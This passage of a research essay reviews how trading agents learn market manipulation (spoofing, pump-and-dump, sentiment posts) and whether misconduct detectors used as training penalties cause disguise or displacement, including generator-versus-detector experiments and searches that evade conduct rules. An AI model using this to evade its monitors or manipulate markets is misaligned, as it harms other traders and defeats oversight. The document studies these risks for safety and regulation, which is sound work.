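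Their data contained 184 prosecuted instances of manipulation on four US and Canadian exchanges, and about 1.25 million other closing prices for comparison. They estimated that manipulators had affected about 1.1% of closing prices, and that there were 308 to 326 unprosecuted instances for every prosecuted one. Regulators had detected some of the unprosecuted instances but lacked the evidence to prosecute.

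The estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests, since all 184 instances came from eight legal cases. When Comerton-Forde and Putniņš left out each case in turn, their model still distinguished that case's manipulated closing prices from other closing prices very well. But this tests only whether the model can identify manipulation that regulators prosecuted. It can find undetected manipulation only if that manipulation shares some characteristics with the prosecuted kind. A misconduct detector has much the same limitation.

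The study also estimates that a 1% larger regulatory budget per stock reduces closing-price manipulation by 2.0% and raises the rate of prosecution by 1.5%. Together, these would reduce the number of prosecuted cases by only about 0.5%, so case counts would hide most of the improvement. The budget estimate relies mainly on changes over time, and budgets rose steadily during the period, so other gradual market changes may have contributed to the estimated effect. The study covers only closing prices, so the manipulation could also have moved elsewhere.

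The remaining manipulation seems to have been hard to detect. For the 1% of closing prices with the highest estimated probability of manipulation, the model's estimated chance of an alert catching it averaged 0.06%, compared with 4.5% for the rest. These are estimates, not observed rates. In some prosecuted cases, however, the price also stayed the same or fell even though the manipulator was trying to raise it. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš think that manipulators trade less aggressively and change their timing to avoid detection.

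### Fewer cases, but larger ones

*Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015) compares suspected insider trading (trading on important information that is not yet public) across 22 exchanges from January 2003 to June 2011. An earlier draft, *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading* (2013), explains that suspected cases were counted from unusually large price movements between six days before a company announcement and two days after it, excluding those that other news could explain. Because the count does not rely on prosecutions, better detection does not automatically raise it.

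They scored each exchange's rules by how many specific practices the rules covered, and its surveillance by how many kinds of manipulation it monitored. The table shows their more cautious estimates for a one-standard-deviation increase in each score. The last column gives a rough figure for total profit, found by multiplying the two effects.

| Increase in | Suspected cases | Profit per case | Total profit |
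|---|---|---|---|
| Detail of trading rules | −23% | +53% | +17% |
| Scope of surveillance | −67% | +26% | −58% |

The surveillance estimates come from the draft. The researchers summarised the published article in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Exchange Trading Rules Effective for Mitigating Insider Trading Activities?* (2015), which gives the same figures for rules but none for surveillance. The 26% figure also excludes the US exchanges. With them included, profit per case rises by 120% and total profit falls by only 27%.

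Aitken and colleagues explain the pattern with Becker's theory that when detection is more likely, only the more profitable trades are worth the risk. The average could rise just because small cases disappear and large ones remain. That would fit the surveillance estimates, but it cannot explain a higher total, because removing cases lowers the total. If the total rose with more detailed rules, some insiders must have made larger trades or used better information. The 17% is weak evidence of this, though, because the two estimates for rules come from different sets of exchanges.

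The evidence on rules also includes something close to an experiment, because in November 2007 an EU directive changed the rules in several countries at once, and not in response to manipulation in any one of them. Suspected cases per million trades then fell from 2.62 to 1.46 on the affected exchanges and from 4.39 to 2.98 on the others. The affected exchanges had a larger percentage fall (44% against 32%) but a smaller absolute one. After adjusting for economic conditions and differences between exchanges, Aitken and colleagues estimated that the directive cut cases by 26% and raised profit per case by 49%. They had no comparable experiment for surveillance, and exchanges that monitor more kinds of manipulation may differ from the rest in other ways.

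One result from Aitken and colleagues supports monitoring many kinds of misconduct together. More detailed rules against spoofing were associated with 39% fewer suspected insider-trading cases, while more detailed rules against insider trading were associated with only 11% fewer. They argue that insiders use spoofing and wash trades to hide their trading, so banning these practices makes it harder to conceal. Exchanges with detailed rules on one practice may also have detailed rules on others, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the spoofing rules alone.

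Some of the fall in suspected cases could reflect insider trading that became harder to detect. In *Legal risk and insider trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta used 530 SEC investigations and two changes in expected penalties to study how insiders respond to a higher risk of punishment. They found that insiders traded less aggressively and earlier, and concentrated on more valuable tips. The more valuable tips would help explain the higher profit per case. But an insider who trades less aggressively, or more than six days before the news, may not cause a price movement that Aitken and colleagues would count. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta interpret their results as evidence of deterrence, though people who gave up insider trading would not appear in a sample of investigations.

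None of these studies covers spoofing. Outside researchers would struggle to measure it before and after the 2011 ban because public market data is anonymous. *Do hedge funds still manipulate stock prices?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for portfolio pumping, in which funds push up the closing prices of stocks they own to improve their reported returns. It confirms an earlier finding of portfolio pumping between 2000 and 2010 but finds no evidence of manipulation by hedge funds from 2011 to 2019. This is encouraging, but the change may be due to something other than enforcement, and funds may have moved to another kind of manipulation.

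### How often other crime moves

Criminologists have more direct evidence on displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects meant to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it occurs. They looked for displacement and its opposite, in which crime also falls outside the project's target. The figures below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

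| What could change | Times examined | Displacement found | Wider benefit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement was therefore far from inevitable, and it was usually incomplete. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented.

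These results are less reassuring for misconduct detectors, because almost half of the examinations concerned crime moving to another place. The closer parallels for an agent in training are a change of method, which resembles disguise, and a change of offence, which resembles displacement as AI developers would encounter it. In those two rows combined, the evaluations found displacement in 25% of examinations and a wider benefit in 15%, so the overall balance between the two depends on the results for place. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud, which would lead evaluators to undercount displacement.

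Whether offenders switch depends on their motivation, the methods they already know and the opportunities nearby. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. People who commit crime for money, or as a career, are more likely to look for an alternative. Manipulative traders are more like this second group, and like the importers in Yang's study, who switched to another way of avoiding duty when enough money was at stake.

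### What traders can tell us about trained agents

A detector that scores every episode enforces its rules far more consistently than a regulator does. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a closing-price manipulator faced about a 0.3% chance of prosecution for each instance. To deter a manipulator who cared only about average profit, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the gain. If a detector catches 95% of violations, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. Training should therefore suppress known misconduct much more reliably than market surveillance does.

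The same consistency gives an agent more reason to change its methods than JPMorgan's traders had, because the agent almost always loses its reward when it spoofs. If displacement seems limited in the market record, weak enforcement may be part of the reason.

A failed attempt at evasion also has much milder consequences for an agent than for a human trader. Suppose a trader tries 100 variations of a scheme, each with an independent 5% chance of detection. The trader has only a 0.6% chance of never being detected. Once regulators catch the trader, they can search old trading records for earlier violations, and the trader may lose a career or go to prison. An agent that makes the same 100 attempts is penalised for about five of them. It keeps the reward from the rest, and training reinforces the variations that earned the most reward.

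Traders also have to guess what surveillance covers. Aitken and colleagues obtained their surveillance data in confidence because manipulators who knew exactly which alerts an exchange used could trade around them. This uncertainty can deter people from offences that nobody is monitoring, which is one explanation for the wider benefits in the crime studies. An agent facing a fixed detector loses that uncertainty as it trains. A penalty for one form of spoofing might still make a neural network less likely to try similar forms, but that protection would weaken if the agent found a profitable one while exploring.

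A new scheme is also riskier for a trader than for an agent whose detector misses it, because prosecutors can still charge the trader under broad laws against fraud and manipulation.

Other differences make evasion less likely. Traders can read the rules, work out what would trigger an alert and plan around it before placing an order. They can also learn from colleagues, as John Edmonds did at JPMorgan. An agent that starts with no knowledge of markets has to discover a scheme by trial and error, using only the actions its developer has provided. This protection is weaker for language models, which may have read about many kinds of misconduct and evasion before reinforcement learning begins. Training can also pool the results of many attempts, so a single discovery affects the whole model.

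Unlike regulators, developers can also test for displacement by training two copies of an agent from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one without. They can then count the violations in each, including those the detector missed.

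## Do learning agents find manipulation without being taught it?

The case against penalties depends on the assumption that an agent can find profitable violations that the detector misses. Byrd's agent learned to spoof without examples, but it traded in a small simulated market with few possible actions. Other researchers have tried different markets and learning methods, and some built in more of the manipulation than others.

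### Supplied tactics and discovered ones

Of these studies, *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) builds the most manipulation into its model. It represents a trader's progress towards an investment target as moves on a small grid, where a blocked square stands for a contract that is hard to trade. The trader can buy or sell honestly, do nothing, or use a ready-made spoofing version of each trade, which can move the block. From one square, the trader can reach the target in two moves by spoofing, compared with four by trading honestly.

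Martínez-Miranda and colleagues calculated the best moves by value iteration, which uses complete knowledge of the rules, so the trader never had to explore. They deliberately chose a grid on which manipulation could pay, and spoofing was among the best moves in most of its squares. When they fined manipulation by raising the cost of each manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, only honest moves remained among the best. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective, since it was still among the best moves in some squares when it had only a 10% chance of working. The fines succeed partly because the model labels every manipulative move correctly, which no learned detector can do.

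In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) placed an AI trader in an artificial market of 900 simulated traders without supplying it with any manipulative actions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful candidates, searched for the most profitable way to make 800 trading decisions. After 15 million runs of the market, it had found a pump-and-dump pattern in which the AI's purchases drove the price up, trend-following traders pushed it further, and the AI sold. Mizuta identified the manipulation from the AI's trades and their effect on the price.

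Mizuta then repeated the search with backtesting, in which the AI's orders cannot change prices. For that reason, the AI did not learn to manipulate this time.

Deep reinforcement learning has also produced strategies for manipulating a financial benchmark, a published price or rate used to calculate payments in other contracts. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, studied these alongside "zero-intelligence" strategies, which follow simple random rules and do not learn. They found that the manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained much more from the benchmark. The losers include people with the opposite stake in the benchmark, who may not trade in that market. SEBI's allegations against Jane Street describe the same pattern, with losses on shares and larger gains on options.

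An agent that a penalty has deterred from spoofing could plausibly turn to manipulating a benchmark, since that does not require cancelled orders. But the manipulator already had a stake in the benchmark, and an agent without one would have to acquire it first.

### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, ask when a market maker's algorithm would learn to spoof. At each step the algorithm knows how much stock it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place a small order, place a large order that it cancels before the next step, trade immediately or do nothing. Its reward is

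change in wealth − *α* × (stock held)²

where *α* measures how much the market maker dislikes holding stock.

Cartea and colleagues count a large buy order followed by a sell order, or a large sell order followed by a buy order, as spoofing, though none of these actions is spoofing by itself. The sequence can be profitable because other traders react to the large order. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, an order to sell Apple shares at the best ask had a 10% chance of trading within a second when the order book was sell-heavy and 19% when it was buy-heavy.

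They proved that the best strategy includes spoofing under certain conditions, rather than observing what one algorithm learned. The main condition is that sell orders trade more readily than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and less readily when it is sell-heavy. All six stocks they tested met it, at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. Each stock therefore has a range of *α* in which the best strategy includes spoofing. Market makers with a low *α* are more likely to fall in this range because they mind less if a fake order trades by accident. As the gap between the best bid and best ask shrinks to zero, spoofing stops being worthwhile.

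The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the best strategy, but an algorithm with limited training may not. It also assumes that a large order always tilts the book. Cartea and colleagues relax the second assumption and find that the result holds even if large orders sometimes fail to tilt the book. The highest failure rate at which it still holds is between 20% and 50% for most of the stocks, and between 4% and 20% for Cisco and Intel.

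They also found a less familiar use of the large order, in which the market maker wants it to trade. If it does, the market maker can quickly resell the stock it bought to traders attracted by the apparent demand. They know of no earlier study of this as a purpose of spoofing. This use also falls outside the Dodd-Frank definition, which requires an intent to cancel the order before execution.

When two such algorithms continued learning in the same simulated market, they learned to exploit each other's spoofing. In one test based on Cisco's order book, the first algorithm never spoofed, while the second spoofed about 13 times in 50 steps. A detector that scored each trader separately would miss the first one's part in the coordination. Starkweather and Nelken had suggested that two trading systems might learn to cooperate in roughly this way. But both algorithms could already spoof before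 they shared a market, so together they learned only to coordinate.

### How price impact makes a round trip profitable

Manipulation can also work without fake orders, because genuine trades move prices too. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, study round trips, in which a trader starts and finishes with no shares. Economists consider a round trip to be price manipulation if the trader can expect to profit solely from the effect of their own trades on the price.

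In their model, an order for *v* shares has two effects. The trader pays a temporary cost of *κv* per share, which affects only that order. The order also moves the market price permanently by

*f*(*v*) = *θv*<sup>*δ*</sup>

where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Because of this exponent, doubling the size of an order less than doubles its permanent effect, so many small purchases raise the price by more than one large purchase of the same total size. Empirical studies typically find this flattening in the immediate effect of individual trades. The model assumes that the permanent effect flattens too.

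Consider a trader who buys *v* shares in each of 20 periods and sells them all in the 21st. Under the model, the expected profit is

420*v* × (*f*(*v*)/2 − *κv*)

The scheme therefore pays if each purchase's permanent effect is more than twice its temporary cost. In the study, *κ* is three times *θ*, so the scheme would lose money at any size if the permanent effect were proportional to order size (*δ* = 1). But *δ* is 0.1, which makes small enough purchases profitable. Buying 0.05 units at a time earns about 0.0005 on average, while buying 1 unit at a time loses about 0.1.

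### How hard the opportunity is to learn

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent with two neural networks, one to choose the size of each trade and the other to estimate future reward. The agent's only inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it trained on 500 rounds of 21 steps. They compared it with a method that used the correct form of the equations but estimated *θ*, *κ* and *δ* from simulated orders. They also calculated a strategy using the true values. The table gives average profits, in ten-thousandths, from tests on 1,000 new price paths. For the estimated strategies, the averages cover 100 repetitions of the whole procedure.

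| Strategy | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the true values | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Learning agent, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |

At low and medium volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit, about a fifth of what the strategy with full knowledge earned. The strategies that used estimates of *δ* did worse because *δ* is hard to measure when prices are noisy. At high volatility, the average estimate from 500 orders was 0.99, while the true value was 0.1.

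High volatility is also the most realistic case, since Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. In that case, neither the agent's profit nor the profit of the strategy with full knowledge was distinguishable from zero. If the agent's true average profit were still 5, it would take about 29,000 tests to show that it was positive. An agent would struggle to learn from such a weak signal in 500 rounds.

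Even the significant profits are weaker evidence of discovery than they look. The reward formula adds the price of the shares the agent buys instead of subtracting it, so buying earns an immediate reward. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the agent sold instead. The simulation also forces the agent to close its position in the last step, so the agent doesn't have to learn the "dump" in the pump-and-dump. By the profit formula above, an agent that bought a steady amount below about 0.14 units per period would profit from that forced sale on average, even if it had learned nothing about moving the price. A more convincing experiment would reward the agent for the cash it gains, then set *δ* to 1 and check that the agent stops making these round trips.

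### A trading agent that posts on social media

Traders can also move prices by spreading false information. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement-learning agent control of a language model that posts about stocks. About every 30 seconds, the agent decided how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number between −1 and 1. The software turned the number into a phrase such as "extremely negative", and Meta's Llama 3.2 wrote a post expressing that opinion. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and nobody told it what the number did.

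The intended victim was a second trader that read a sample of recent posts about once a minute. It used another language model to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then traded in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. Both traders sent their orders to a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and a fund. The agent's orders could affect the order book, unlike in Mizuta's backtest, but the historical traders could not react to them.

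Byrd ran 180 trials in which the agent could not post and 180 in which it could. The agent's average profit was about $533 without posts and $803 with them, an increase of 50%. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to manipulate the other trader with its posts.

That conclusion is based on comparing profits, which leaves room for doubt. The sentiment trader's average loss grew by 14%, but only from about $17 to $20. Almost all of the agent's extra $270 must therefore have come from the replayed orders. This could happen if the sentiment trader's purchases and sales moved prices in the agent's favour, but Byrd does not measure that effect directly. The results also varied a great deal. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the $270 difference would be about $200, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Comparing the same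 stock on the same day with and without posts might give a more precise answer.

Byrd also tested the posting agent only on the hour of trading it had trained on. When the agent traded without the sentiment trader, it averaged more than $500 in that hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour; much of what it had learned did not carry over. The sentiment trader does not learn, so it never came to distrust the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that learns, which might start to ignore the feed once manipulation became severe.

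A simple follow-up would keep the trained agent's trading unchanged but replace the sentiment it chose for its posts with random values. If the posts were making money, profits should fall. The follow-up could also check whether the agent tended to praise stocks just before selling them.

If the effect is real, a detector that analyses only orders could miss manipulation, however good its analysis. Byrd's spoofing detector uses only orders, so an agent could post misleading messages without raising the detector's score.

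### Known tactics and new ones

The manipulation in all of these studies is of a kind already known. The closest to an exception is the large order that Cartea and colleagues' market maker aims to fill, which is a variant of spoofing. Economists had described even the profitable round trip in theory by 2004.

This may partly reflect how researchers look for manipulation. Cartea and colleagues defined the sequence they were looking for, and Mizuta recognised a familiar price pattern. If an agent found a harmful strategy that resembled no known offence, researchers could easily mistake it for skilful trading.

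However, a penalty can cause displacement even if the violation is new only to the detector. Pump-and-dump schemes are old, but a detector trained on spoofing has no examples of them. The simulations therefore support the claim that agents can find violations outside a detector's training data. They do not show that a penalty causes agents to do so, because none of them penalised an agent with a narrow detector and then looked for other violations. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues did fine their trader, but for every manipulative action, so it had no unpunished violation to move to.

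### Intent and liability

Proving what a trader intended is harder when nobody designed the scheme. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an article in which the firm's lawyers discuss how regulators could establish an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself. The article covers two US fraud laws, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the wire fraud statute. If a developer asked only for profit, regulators would have no evidence like the testimony of Coscia's programmer.

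The developer's own knowledge could still matter. A firm that discovers its agent is spoofing and keeps using it looks much more culpable than one that never noticed, which gives firms a reason not to look. Rules that do not depend on intent reduce this problem. CME's rule also covers reckless disregard for orderly trading, and Cartea and colleagues note that EU rules require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour. But testing before deployment may not be enough. Kurshan and colleagues note that current rules on financial models are designed for fixed algorithms that a firm can validate once, whereas a learning agent may change afterwards. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation can also fail to deter manipulation by AI.

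The profitable round trip is even harder to prosecute because it consists entirely of genuine trades. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg's *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* describes a sharp split among US federal appeals courts over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

These gaps in the law can also appear in detectors, because many labelled examples come from enforcement cases, which are less likely to include conduct that regulators cannot prosecute. An agent could then learn a harmful strategy that neither the law nor the detector clearly covers.

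### Evidence from outside simulators

There is fairly good evidence that agents can find manipulation in simulated markets, especially spoofing and pump-and-dump, but much less for real markets. None of these experiments involved an agent trading with real money, and the examples of AI discovering manipulation that Ropes & Gray mentions are also academic studies. Cartea and colleagues came closest to real trading because they measured how often real Nasdaq orders would trade, but they still had to assume how the market would respond to the algorithm's own large orders.

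False information can move prices. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* describes an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon that triggered $500 billion in stock market losses within minutes. This does not show that a trading agent would learn to produce such an image for profit. Michael Wellman, who helped develop one of the first simulations of spoofing, says in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* that "supercharged manipulation is likely". But he is predicting that people will deliberately use AI to manipulate markets, which is a different danger from an agent discovering manipulation by itself.

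Whether agents discover manipulation will depend heavily on how firms train them. Cartea and colleagues note that learning in a live market is expensive because the algorithm has to experiment, so firms realistically do most or all of the training offline. If the agent trains on recorded prices, which never react to its orders, Mizuta's result suggests that it will not discover how to profit from moving them. A simulator in which prices do react is more realistic, and so more useful for training, but it also lets the agent discover manipulation.

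## Does disguise make manipulation unprofitable?

An agent that learns to manipulate the market still has to evade the detector, and changing its orders to do so may reduce its profit. A developer who keeps improving the detector could therefore succeed without catching every form of spoofing, as long as the undetected forms earn less than honest trading.

Spoofing is a promising case for this strategy because a fake order achieves nothing unless other traders react to it. A language model that cheats on a coding test may lose nothing by hiding the cheating, since its reward can be the same however well it does so.

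### What makes a fake order effective

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, used records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to study which orders move prices. They trained a small neural network on a million orders to predict how the price would move in the second after each one. They then gave it hypothetical orders of different sizes, placed at different distances from the best price.

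In Fabre and Challet's tests, larger orders moved the network's predicted price more, and so did orders closer to the best price. Such orders also make a spoofer easier to notice, so a spoofer who avoids detection by placing smaller or more distant orders loses some of the effect. Placing a fake order closer to the best price also makes it more likely that somebody will trade with it. The evidence is fairly thin, because Fabre and Challet tried each combination of size and distance at only ten moments, and the network predicts price movements without establishing what causes them.

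Fabre and Challet also built a detector on this idea. It flags an order if the network predicts that a spoofer would profit from placing it, after allowing for the risk that the order is filled. If the predictions are right, no unflagged order would be worth placing as a spoof. But the detector flagged about 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500 that traders placed over four days in December 2024. They describe the flagged orders as ones that could spoof the market, which is much weaker than evidence that they did. A penalty based on this detector could therefore fall on a lot of honest trading.

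### A generator against a detector

In *Market Manipulation*, Wang and Wellman (2020) measured the cost of disguise by training one neural network to hide spoofing and another to detect it. They used simulated orders because, as Wang explained in a talk at FINRA, there are too few labelled real cases to train on. The simulated market came from their 2017 model, in which some traders learn from the order book and others ignore it.

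They recorded three sets of orders under the same market conditions:

- A spoofer buys shares, places large fake buy orders just below the best bid, and sells once the price has risen. (In half the runs it does the reverse.)
- A trader follows the same scheme for buying and selling but places no fake orders.
- An honest market maker centres its buying and selling prices on its estimate of the stock's value.

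The training then proceeded in rounds:

1. Train a detector to distinguish the spoofer's orders from the market maker's.
2. Hold the detector fixed and train a generator, a network that rewrites the spoofer's orders so that the detector takes them for market making.
3. Put the rewritten orders into the simulated market and measure their effect on prices.
4. Retrain the detector on the original and rewritten orders, then return to step 2.

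The generator minimises a loss with two parts:

*L* = −∑ log(1 − *D*(*G*(*x*))) + *μ* × (1/*N*) ∑ ‖*G*(*x*) − *x*‖²

Here *x* is one of the spoofer's *N* order sequences, *G*(*x*) is the rewritten version and *D* is the probability the detector gives that a sequence is manipulative. The first part rewards evasion, since a sequence the detector rates 99% likely to be manipulative adds 4.6 to the loss, while one it rates 1% likely adds 0.01. The second part is the squared difference between the original and rewritten orders, weighted by *μ*, which Wang and Wellman set to 1. They included this part to preserve the orders' effect on prices, assuming that similar orders have similar effects.

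To measure that effect, they calculated what they call manipulation intensity:

*δ* = (*P*<sub>disguised</sub> − *P*<sub>honest</sub>) ÷ (*P*<sub>original</sub> − *P*<sub>honest</sub>)

Each *P* is the average trade price from the moment the manipulation starts. In all three runs, the same traders arrive at the same times with the same valuations, so any difference in price comes from the orders being tested. Suppose the average price is $100.00 without fake orders, $100.40 with the original ones and $100.20 with the disguised ones. The intensity is then 0.5, meaning that the disguised orders had half the effect of the original ones. Wang and Wellman count intensities below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1.

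### What three rounds of disguise cost

The table gives the results on 2,048 held-out sets of orders. Transaction risk is the number of trades the agent makes during the manipulation stage, divided by the number of times it arrives to place orders. A high value is bad for a spoofer, who doesn't want the fake orders to trade.

| Orders | Payoff | Manipulation intensity | Transaction risk | Caught by old detector | Caught by retrained detector |
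|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofing | 411 | 1 | 0 | – | 100% |
| First disguise | 362 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.59% | 100% |
| Second disguise | 310 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0% | 100% |
| Third disguise | 303 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0% | 100% |
| Same trades, no fake orders | 324 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Honest market maker | 121 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0% | 0% |

The fake orders originally added 87 to the spoofer's payoff (411 − 324). The first disguise reduced that gain to 38. With the second and third disguises, the spoofer earned slightly less than it would have from the same trades without fake orders. Only the original spoofing and the first disguise increased the payoff significantly.

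The detector in use never caught more than 0.59% of a new disguise, so detection did not make spoofing unprofitable. But each improved detector ruled out the more effective forms. The first disguise still used large orders close to the best price, while later ones used orders that were either smaller or less prominent, and more of their orders traded by accident. Insider traders seem to accept a similar loss of effectiveness, since Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that they traded less aggressively when the legal risk was higher.

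These payoffs also determine how large a penalty must be to make honest trading the better choice. Suppose the developer subtracts *λ* whenever the detector flags a session, and the detector never flags the honest version of the trades. Against the old detector, the first disguise remains the better choice until *λ* exceeds 38 ÷ 0.0059, or about 6,400, which is almost 18 times the disguise's whole payoff. With the retrained detector, any *λ* above 38 is enough. By the second round, honest trading is at least as attractive as the disguise even without a penalty.

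But Wang and Wellman don't report how often the detectors flagged the trades without fake orders. The detectors learned to distinguish spoofing from market making, and these trades are neither. If a detector flagged them often, penalising flagged trades would also discourage honest trading.

The intensity figures also need careful interpretation, because the market maker scores 0.15 even though its balanced orders should not move the price on average. This may be partly because negative values are counted as zero, which turns random price movements into a positive average. The third disguise scored 0.22, so it was hardly more manipulative than honest market making.

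The results may also exaggerate the cost of disguise. Wang and Wellman kept only the 10,944 of 30,000 simulated runs in which the original spoofer had traded successfully and moved the price by at least ten ticks (a tick is the smallest possible price step). Another strategy would probably do somewhat worse in runs chosen for the original's success, even if it worked equally well across all runs.

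### A generator that does not seek profit

A more serious limitation is that the generator is not trained to make money. It learns to look like a market maker while staying close to the original orders, and the simulator calculates the payoff only afterwards. An agent that learned from its profits might find a disguise that kept more of the gain. Wang and Wellman acknowledge that "a more clever form of adaptation" might do so.

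The type of trader being imitated also matters. A market maker's orders are roughly balanced, so imitating one removes much of the imbalance that misleads other traders. Imitating an honest trader who only wants to buy might reduce the manipulator's profit less.

The experiment also cannot show displacement to other violations, because the generator can only rewrite spoofing orders and its loss increases as it moves away from the original tactic. By the second round, disguised spoofing is no longer profitable, so a profit-seeking agent that could choose other tactics would have a strong reason to look for a different violation.

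The 100% in the last column is the share of new disguised examples that the retrained detector caught, all from generators it had already trained against. The next generator evaded it completely, so the figure does not show that the detector was hard to evade. A better test is to freeze the final detector and train new attackers against it.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) did this outside finance, with detectors for campaigns of online manipulation. A detector trained only once missed up to 81% of the activity of new attackers that had trained against it. The full method, which trains detectors and attackers together, reduced the worst figure to 23%. Variety among the attackers was important, because a detector trained against one kind missed 31% of that kind but 64% of another. Repeated retraining can therefore make a detector considerably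 harder to evade, though these attackers were trying only to avoid detection and might have been less effective at manipulation as a result.

### Traders that search for a cheaper disguise

TradeGauntlet, the simulator from Nandi and colleagues, comes closer to testing a profit-seeking agent. It separates gates, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, from detectors, which examine orders afterwards. Nandi and colleagues tested both on scripted traders, traders that search for a good strategy, and language models. For each control, they measured how many sessions raised an alert, how much a trader could still gain from moving prices, and what the control cost honest traders.

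The gain is again the difference between final wealth with a price response and without one. It is measured in tick-lots, where one tick-lot is one price step on one lot of shares. Because the result depends on how strongly prices respond, the tests used a deliberately strong response and others fitted to Nasdaq data for individual stocks.

The search worked much like training with a misconduct penalty. It scored each candidate strategy by its average gain minus 100 times the share of sessions in which it triggered one of four fixed conduct rules. The first search tried 80 candidates, and later ones tried up to 800. Nandi and colleagues tested the first search's winner on 100 price paths not used in the search. The table compares gains per session with no gate in place. The scripted spoofer triggered the rules in every session, while the strategies found by search never did.

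| Price response | Scripted spoofer | First search | Best of all searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 12.06 | 9.78 (81%) | 9.98 (83%) |
| Fitted to Microsoft | 5.86 | 2.84 (48%) | 5.03 (86%) |
| Fitted to Intel | 4.32 | 2.00 (46%) | 3.32 (77%) |

On the Microsoft response, evading the rules seemed to reduce the gain by half after a short search but by only 14% after a longer one. The measured loss from disguise may therefore depend as much on how hard the agent searched as on the detector. Wang and Wellman's result warrants caution for the same reason, since their generator did not search for profitable disguises.

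The percentages are rough, because Nandi and colleagues picked the best scores after seeing the test results, and some of the searches used different test paths. The scripted spoofer may also not be the best undisguised strategy, in which case the true cost of disguise is higher.

The searched strategies lost about 16 to 25 tick-lots per session overall in most settings, because they had to accept unfavourable prices to trade immediately. Moving the price reduced this loss but did not eliminate it. An agent rewarded for total profit would have done better by not trading, unless it had another reason to make the trades.

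Evasion was also less reliable when prices were more volatile. Nandi and colleagues replayed the strategies from the first search on 30 stretches of real Nasdaq prices for each stock. Without a gate, the strategies now raised alerts in 16 to 23 of the 30. Repeating the search on real prices reduced this to 3 or 4, but under the strong response the gain fell from 9.73 to 2.70. With the Intel response the gain was no longer detectable, while with the Microsoft response the average hardly changed. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few price paths, but they suggest that disguise can reduce the gain from manipulation much more in a real market than in a calm simulator.

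### A learned detector that held up

Fixed rules are easy to evade, so Nandi and colleagues also trained a simple detector on seven features of each trader's orders. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions of the strategies that had evaded the rules. A simpler check, which compares the number of orders and cancellations with the number of trades, flagged 76% of those sessions.

The strategies had not been designed to evade the learned detector, so this alone would prove little. But a new search for strategies that would raise no alerts from the fixed rules, the simpler check or the learned detector found none. This is the best evidence in TradeGauntlet that a detector can withstand a search directed against it.

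The test was still narrow. The detector had trained on the same family of strategies that the search could choose from. Every strategy in that family shared a feature that the honest traders in the test lacked, and the detector relied on that feature more than on any other. Nandi and colleagues did not test manipulators without it, which might be much harder to catch. The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker that placed large orders.

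### Controls that hide one another

One of the gates made one of the fixed rules impossible to trigger, whatever the trader was trying to do. The gate capped a trader's total waiting orders on each side of the book at twice the usual quantity at the best price, while the rule raised an alert when a group of orders reached three times that quantity.

With the cap, the scripted spoofer triggered no alerts but still made about half its original gain under the responses fitted to Microsoft and Intel. Someone who looked only at the alerts would wrongly conclude that the cap had stopped the spoofing.

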